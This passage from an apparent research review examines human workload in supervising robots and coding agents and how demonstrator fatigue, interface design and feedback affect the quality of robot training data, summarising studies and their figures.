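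Each extra robot may also add more workload the longer a person works. In *From One to Many* (2024), a study of people interacting with a swarm, participants found the task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer interactions. This effect might not appear in a ten-minute test with many robots or in a long test with one.

Most of the evidence about people who collect robot data full-time comes from journalism. China's robot data collectors work far longer days than participants in these experiments. Some soon quit, and fatigue may be a reason, but so may low pay and boredom. Researchers could learn more by collecting ratings every hour or two over several shifts, along with response times and mistakes. They would also need to follow people who quit, because those who stay probably tolerate the work best.

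### Programmers who supervise software agents

People now supervise several machines at once in software development as well as robotics. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can write software, run commands and change files by themselves, while a developer gives instructions and checks the results.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Although 83% agreed that agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of the developers gave both answers. The most common complaints were about understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

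These answers are compatible, because developers can save a lot of typing and still find the remaining work hard. An hour of checking may be more tiring than an hour of programming, even if the whole job takes less time. Developers who found monitoring agents during other tasks more demanding also tended to agree more strongly that agents had made their work less satisfying (ρ = 0.34). This moderate correlation doesn't show which causes the other.

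Supervisors can also reduce their workload by checking less. In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. A developer who approves requests without reading them can run many agents but knows less about what they do.

The survey included only current users, so it left out anyone who had given up on agents because supervising them was too much work. Wu and colleagues also didn't aim for a representative sample. They wrote their own questions, so their percentages can't be converted into NASA-TLX scores or compared with ratings from robot studies.

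Some studies have used NASA-TLX for narrower programming jobs. *AgentStepper* (2026) compared people who debugged coding agents with and without a special debugger. Those with the debugger reported less workload on all three tasks, and the differences were largest for performance and frustration. The study left out physical demand because participants worked at a computer. Leaving it out is reasonable for a short test, but over a full day it would mean missing sore eyes and wrists.

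*Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) found Raw TLX scores of about 10 out of 20 for people using GitHub Copilot, and about 5 for people who could both edit the result directly and give instructions in words. Scores were just as low when people could only edit directly, so the benefit seems to come from direct editing, or from some other difference between the programs, rather than from combining editing with instructions. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), some professional programmers noticed only after several tasks that the performance item was reversed.

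Knowing what supervisors do helps in estimating fan-out for coding agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects and identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand, and updating instructions and other material for later use. Only waiting clearly leaves time for another agent. Some developers handed part of the supervision to other agents, which saves time only if checking those agents takes less work than supervising directly.

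Reading alone could take up all of a supervisor's time. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens per second, while an adult reads about 5.3. A minute of output would take about 6.4 to 8.9 minutes to read. If an agent worked for one minute and then waited while its supervisor read everything, fan-out would be at most about (1 + 6.4) / 6.4 = 1.2. Yet most of the 14 experienced developers Long and colleagues interviewed ran two to four sessions at once, and one had sent small tasks to 20. This is possible only if they read selectively or the agents spend part of their time running tests and other programs.

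Long and colleagues then tested whether better tools would help. Sixteen developers worked on two small apps, each with six tasks, for up to 20 minutes per app. They used GitHub Copilot alone for one app and with ParallelPilot for the other, in a balanced order. ParallelPilot shows which tasks depend on each other, keeps a log for each agent and has a dashboard that marks agents waiting for an answer.

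| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks finished (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching (1–7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant. Participants ran about one more agent at a time and still found tracking them easier, so workload doesn't have to rise with the number of agents. They also knew sooner when an agent needed intervention, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or think their interventions worked significantly better.

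The developers all worked at the company that built the tool, which may have made their ratings more favourable. The task also left out a large part of the job, reviewing code and merging the agents' changes. Reviewing unfamiliar code was the activity that developers in the survey most often found demanding. If the task had included review, the extra agent might have produced more work than its supervisor could check in 20 minutes.

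## Does a lighter workload produce better training data?

The expectation that a robot that is easy to teach will also learn well combines three claims: that an interface feels easier, that people produce more usable demonstrations per hour with it, and that policies trained on those demonstrations perform better. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. With *DexDirect*, people reported less workload and produced more than three times as many successful demonstrations as with TeleDex. But this count doesn't measure how useful the demonstrations are for training, because a demonstration counts as successful if the task gets done, and a policy also learns from every detour and pause.

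### Ease of use and policy performance in the same study

Li and colleagues compared kinesthetic teaching, a virtual-reality controller and a 3D mouse on ease of use and policy performance. The participants were twelve students of computer science or engineering, half of whom considered themselves experts at training robot policies. After practising, they had to give five successful demonstrations with each method. Everyone demonstrated turning a glass upside down and either opening a drawer or pressing a sanitiser bottle. They filled in NASA-TLX after each method.

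The researchers trained the policies on demonstrations from someone else, who had practised all three methods equally. This person gave 100 demonstrations per method for each task, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each set of 100. Ratings for the two control devices didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them as teleoperation.

| Measure | Based on | Better result |
|---|---|---|
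| Mental demand and frustration | 12 participants | Kinesthetic teaching |
| Physical demand | 12 participants | Teleoperation |
| Practice time | 12 participants | Kinesthetic teaching |
| Preferred for controlling the robot | 12 participants | Kinesthetic teaching |
| Preferred for large-scale data collection | 12 participants | Teleoperation |
| Policy success with the drawer and the glass | One demonstrator | Kinesthetic teaching |
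| Policy success with the sanitiser | One demonstrator | Teleoperation |

The participants rated kinesthetic teaching best overall, but most would choose teleoperation to collect a lot of data. Li and colleagues attribute this to the physical effort of kinesthetic teaching and the time it takes to replay each demonstration. A workload score from a few demonstrations is therefore a poor guide to which method people would prefer for hundreds.

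An easy method can also produce bad data, as happened in the sanitiser task. Participants rated kinesthetic teaching as favourably for this task as for the others. But pressing hard enough required an extra replay after the teacher had finished, and that replay made the recorded commands jerky.

Li and colleagues use a measure called action variance to explain why some data is easier to learn from. For each recorded action, a computer finds the moments in the dataset when the robot was in the most similar positions, and calculates

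action variance = average of (a − ā)²

where a is the recorded action and ā is the average action at those similar moments. Suppose the gripper is in front of the drawer knob in four demonstrations. If the teacher moves it 2 cm to the left every time, the variance is 0. If the teacher moves it 2 cm to the left twice and 2 cm to the right twice, the average movement is 0 and the variance is 4 cm². A policy can't tell from the position alone which way to go.

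Kinesthetic teaching had lower action variance than teleoperation for the drawer and the glass, but not for the sanitiser. Teleoperation covered a wider variety of positions, which also helps a policy. Li and colleagues therefore combined a few kinesthetic demonstrations with more from the virtual-reality controller. The resulting policies succeeded about 20% more often on average than those trained on a single method. For the glass, however, the mixture succeeded 75% of the time and kinesthetic teaching alone 70%, a difference of one attempt in 20. With only 20 attempts each, two policies that both succeed half the time would differ by 20 points or more by chance in about a quarter of comparisons.

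Lower mental demand coincided with better policies in two of the three tasks, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Kinesthetic teaching gives the teacher direct control of every joint, so it might produce cleaner movements regardless of how demanding the teacher finds it. Li and colleagues also left the six less experienced participants, who were the most likely to have struggled, out of their analysis of data quality because those participants' demonstrations were so noisy.

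### How a struggling teacher could spoil the data

A tired or overloaded teacher might take a roundabout path, pause to think, or skip a step. Researchers know more about how these faults affect a policy than about how often a high workload causes them.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, describes an experiment with a two-armed robot that moved blocks. The team trained four policies, each on 100 demonstrations, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. It measured path length and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

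| Measure | No detours | Detours in 80% of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Path in the demonstrations | 0.83 m | 1.04 m |
| Path taken by the policy | 0.94 m | 1.13 m |
| Jerk in the demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of the policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 4.21 |
| Time the policy needed | 25.3 s | 32.6 s |

The average path grew by about 0.21 m in the demonstrations and 0.19 m in the policy's attempts, so the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance. It reproduced only 45% of the extra jerk. Training smoothed out much of the shakiness but left most of the detours, and the robot took 29% longer.

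The team added these detours on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often tired teachers make them, but the same paper suggests that poor equipment can cause them. When operators steered a simulated gripper to a 2 cm target, they needed about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with a delay of 200 milliseconds and 62 seconds with a delay of 800 milliseconds. The Maniformer team explains that people overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up, and then reverse. Even a rested teacher would have trouble giving a clean demonstration with such delays.

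The team also timed how long people could work before they reported discomfort. The average was 62 minutes with an ordinary screen and 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset. The headset average excludes two of the nine sessions, which lasted 3 and 8 minutes. Including them lowers it to about 16 minutes. The paper doesn't report whether the demonstrations got worse as people became uncomfortable.

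Demonstrations that skip a step can harm a policy more than demonstrations that take a detour. In another of the team's experiments, a robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block started outside its camera's view. In some demonstrations, the operator first made the robot lean over to look. In others, the operator already knew where the block was and reached straight for it. Policies trained on demonstrations that included the look chose the correct hand in all 30 attempts and completed the whole task in 60% of attempts. Policies trained without it chose the correct hand no more often than chance. They completed the task in 33% of attempts if the operator had seen the block directly during the demonstrations, and in 40% if the operator had only the robot's view and knew in advance where the block was.

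Reaching straight for the block is presumably less work than looking first. A teacher who has already moved it forty times may well stop looking, and the lighter workload would then make the data worse, even though each demonstration would still succeed.

### Measuring the quality of demonstrations

If researchers could measure the quality of a demonstration directly, they could check whether it falls as workload rises. In *Consistency Matters*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how much a teacher's demonstrations vary. They calculate up to ten properties of each movement, including path length, jerk, the torque in the robot's joints and the distance from the joints' limits. They then find the range of each property across a set of demonstrations by subtracting the lowest value from the highest. For example, if three demonstrations have paths of 80, 85 and 90 cm, the range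 is 10 cm.

The researchers tested this measure in two experiments with kinesthetic teaching. In the first, 24 people taught a robot to press buttons on a box, with three sets of nine demonstrations on each of two days. In the second, 30 people taught another robot, before and after some practice, to move a bottle past an obstacle without tilting or jerking it enough to spill the liquid. A clustering algorithm sorted the sets of demonstrations into consistent and inconsistent, and the researchers trained a separate model on each set.

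| Average success score | Consistent sets | Inconsistent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons, demonstrated positions | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Buttons, new positions | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Bottle, demonstrated positions | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Bottle, new positions | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The differences are large, but the bottle scores should be interpreted with care. Half of each score depends on picking up the bottle and putting it in the right place, and the other half on how smoothly and how upright the robot carries it. Jerk is also one of the properties that define consistency, so jerky demonstrations could lower the score even if the robot delivered the bottle every time. The button scores don't have this problem.

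According to the paper, the ranges predict 70% of the variation in success at the demonstrated positions in the first experiment and 89% in the second. The second figure may be too optimistic because its model includes interactions between the properties. Nine properties have 36 possible pairs, and the experiment produced only 60 sets of demonstrations, so the model can fit the data well partly by chance.

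Sakr and colleagues list fatigue among the reasons why demonstrations vary, but they didn't measure it. In the button task, the average success score rose from 0.52 for the first set to 0.85 for the last. The improvement came between the two days, and the three sets within each day did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that 27 demonstrations in a row did not tire people enough to spoil the data, although practice may have made up for the tiredness.

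Other measures of quality are easy to calculate but hard to interpret. Slow demonstrations often come from less skilled people. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) reports an average of 143 time steps for the better operators and 304 for the worst ones in a task with a can. But some measures of smoothness mostly reflect how long a demonstration takes. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (2026) gives the example of a movement repeated at half the speed. The path is identical, but the slow version scores as much less smooth on spectral arc length, a common measure, and as smoother on jerk. A tired teacher who slows down could therefore seem to get better or worse, depending on the measure.

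Another measure in the same paper rated failed demonstrations in which the gripper hovered as cleaner than successful ones in which it made firm contact with the object. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) also found that path length and jerk did not consistently indicate quality across tasks and datasets. Training a policy on the data and testing it is still the safest check.

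### Getting more from each demonstration

Teachers can also waste effort on good demonstrations that the robot doesn't need. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, treat this as a problem of missing information. A teacher sees only a few of the robot's attempts, guesses from them what it can do, and uses that guess to choose the next demonstration. If the guess is wrong, the teacher may repeat what the robot has already learned and leave out other situations.

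They measure teaching efficacy, which is how well the robot can handle the whole range of situations it should learn. They also measure teaching efficiency, which is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. Suppose a robot has to remove unhealthy plants from a tray. If it can handle 60% of the positions after six demonstrations, the teacher's efficiency is 10 points per demonstration. If another teacher reaches 84% with three well-chosen demonstrations, that teacher's efficiency is 28 points per demonstration, which is 180% higher.

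In two experiments with 30 and 36 people, Sena and Howard found that feedback and guidance improved teaching efficiency by about 169% to 180% compared with unguided teaching. The benefit may also last after the guidance ends. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) found that novices who had received guidance on some skills also taught better on new tasks without guidance.

Fewer demonstrations should mean less total work, but efficiency measures don't include the effort of studying the feedback and deciding what to show next. If a teacher gives half as many demonstrations but finds each one twice as tiring, the total workload stays the same.

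### Does it help to see what the robot has learned?

*Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration* (Mehak, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposes an experiment to test whether teachers have a lower workload if they understand how the robot learns. Two groups would guide a robot arm by hand, but only one would receive an explanation of how it learns. The researchers planned to use NASA-TLX and measure pupil size. The paper contains no results.

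Experiments have given mixed results. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025), four people demonstrated movements with a device on their hand. They rated their workload with and without a display that showed how feasible each movement was for the robot. The scales ran from 0 to 9.5, and higher numbers meant more workload on every item, including performance.

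| Item | With the display | Without the display |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5.50 | 4.38 |
| Physical demand | 6.75 | 6.88 |
| Temporal demand | 2.62 | 2.88 |
| Performance | 2.00 | 5.50 |
| Effort | 4.50 | 3.88 |

Only the difference in performance is statistically significant, and it also determines which condition looks easier. These five items average 4.3 with the display and 4.7 without it, but if performance is left out, the averages are 4.8 and 4.5. People felt much more successful with the display, but they may also have had to think more, because it showed them that a movement was a problem for the robot and left them to work out why.

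The type of feedback matters too. A later study with a similar method, *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026), found that visual feedback improved the performance rating when people inserted a peg, and that touch feedback significantly increased effort and frustration when they traced a circle.

Feedback can also lead people to keep teaching when more teaching won't help. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into bins. With feedback, the character moved towards the bin it expected before the teacher's answer appeared. This improved learning when the character started with a strong but wrong assumption, and made no difference when it started without one. A third version couldn't take the objects' shapes into account, so it could never learn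 one of the rules. With feedback, people gave this version more demonstrations and it performed worse, but they formed a more accurate idea of what it couldn't do.

A signal helps only if people understand it. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real robot that looked towards the bin it expected, only nine of 17 people realised what the look meant. Teaching improved for those nine but not for the other eight.

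Seeing a robot make progress may still make people more willing to continue teaching it. In the TU Wien thesis *Learning from Demonstrations*, Gietl (2025) had 24 people teach a humanoid robot to move objects in virtual reality. Participants thought better of robots that learned quickly, but their motivation and confidence in their own teaching depended on whether the robot eventually succeeded, not on how fast it learned. These results concern motivation and perceptions rather than workload, and motivated people can still find the work exhausting.

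Another option is to tell operators after each attempt what went wrong and how to correct it. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) tested software that does this in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*. Three novices steered a humanoid robot as it passed an object from one hand to the other. The one who received feedback had an average quality score of 9.4 out of 10, compared with 8.2 and 5.6 for the two who didn't. But the same software gave the advice and the scores, so it had in effect coached this person on how to score well. The analysis also took 43 seconds after an attempt of about 50 seconds, or 20 seconds if it started during the attempt. Waiting could be a welcome rest or an annoyance, but Narayanan and colleagues didn't measure workload. They also didn't train a policy on the demonstrations.

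### Do workload scores predict how well a policy performs?

No published study seems to compare each teacher's workload score with the performance of a policy trained on that teacher's data. Several studies have collected both kinds of information without connecting them. Li and colleagues collected workload ratings from 12 people but trained their policies on demonstrations from a different person. Agarwal and colleagues collected workload ratings and 764 demonstrations from 18 people, but reported the success of the trained policies by task, not by teacher. Smith and colleagues found that their robot improved less with novices' corrections than with experts', but the groups differed in experience and equipment, which could also explain the result.

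The closest evidence comes from *RoboCrowd* (2024), which let members of the public operate a robot and rate the experience. People who found the robot less intuitive or less interesting to control, or felt that it hadn't done what they wanted, tended to give worse demonstrations. The correlations were weak, the questions weren't from NASA-TLX, and people judged the demonstrations by watching them rather than by training a policy for each user.

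Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret. Beginners may report a high workload and give poor demonstrations because they lack practice, in which case a more comfortable controller might reduce the workload without improving the data. Teachers who know that their demonstrations went badly will also report this in the performance item, which raises their workload score. Part of the correlation would then only reflect people's ability to recognise their own mistakes.

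A better study would have each teacher use two interfaces and train a separate policy on each set of demonstrations. Researchers could then check whether the policy improves most for the people whose workload falls most, and analyse the performance item separately. They would need about 85 teachers for an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3. Recruiting that many people and training large neural networks on their demonstrations would be a lot of work, but simpler models can learn from a handful of demonstrations. In the button experiment, Sakr and colleagues trained 144 models, each on nine demonstrations from one person. Completing Raw TLX after every set would have taken each participant less than six minutes in total.
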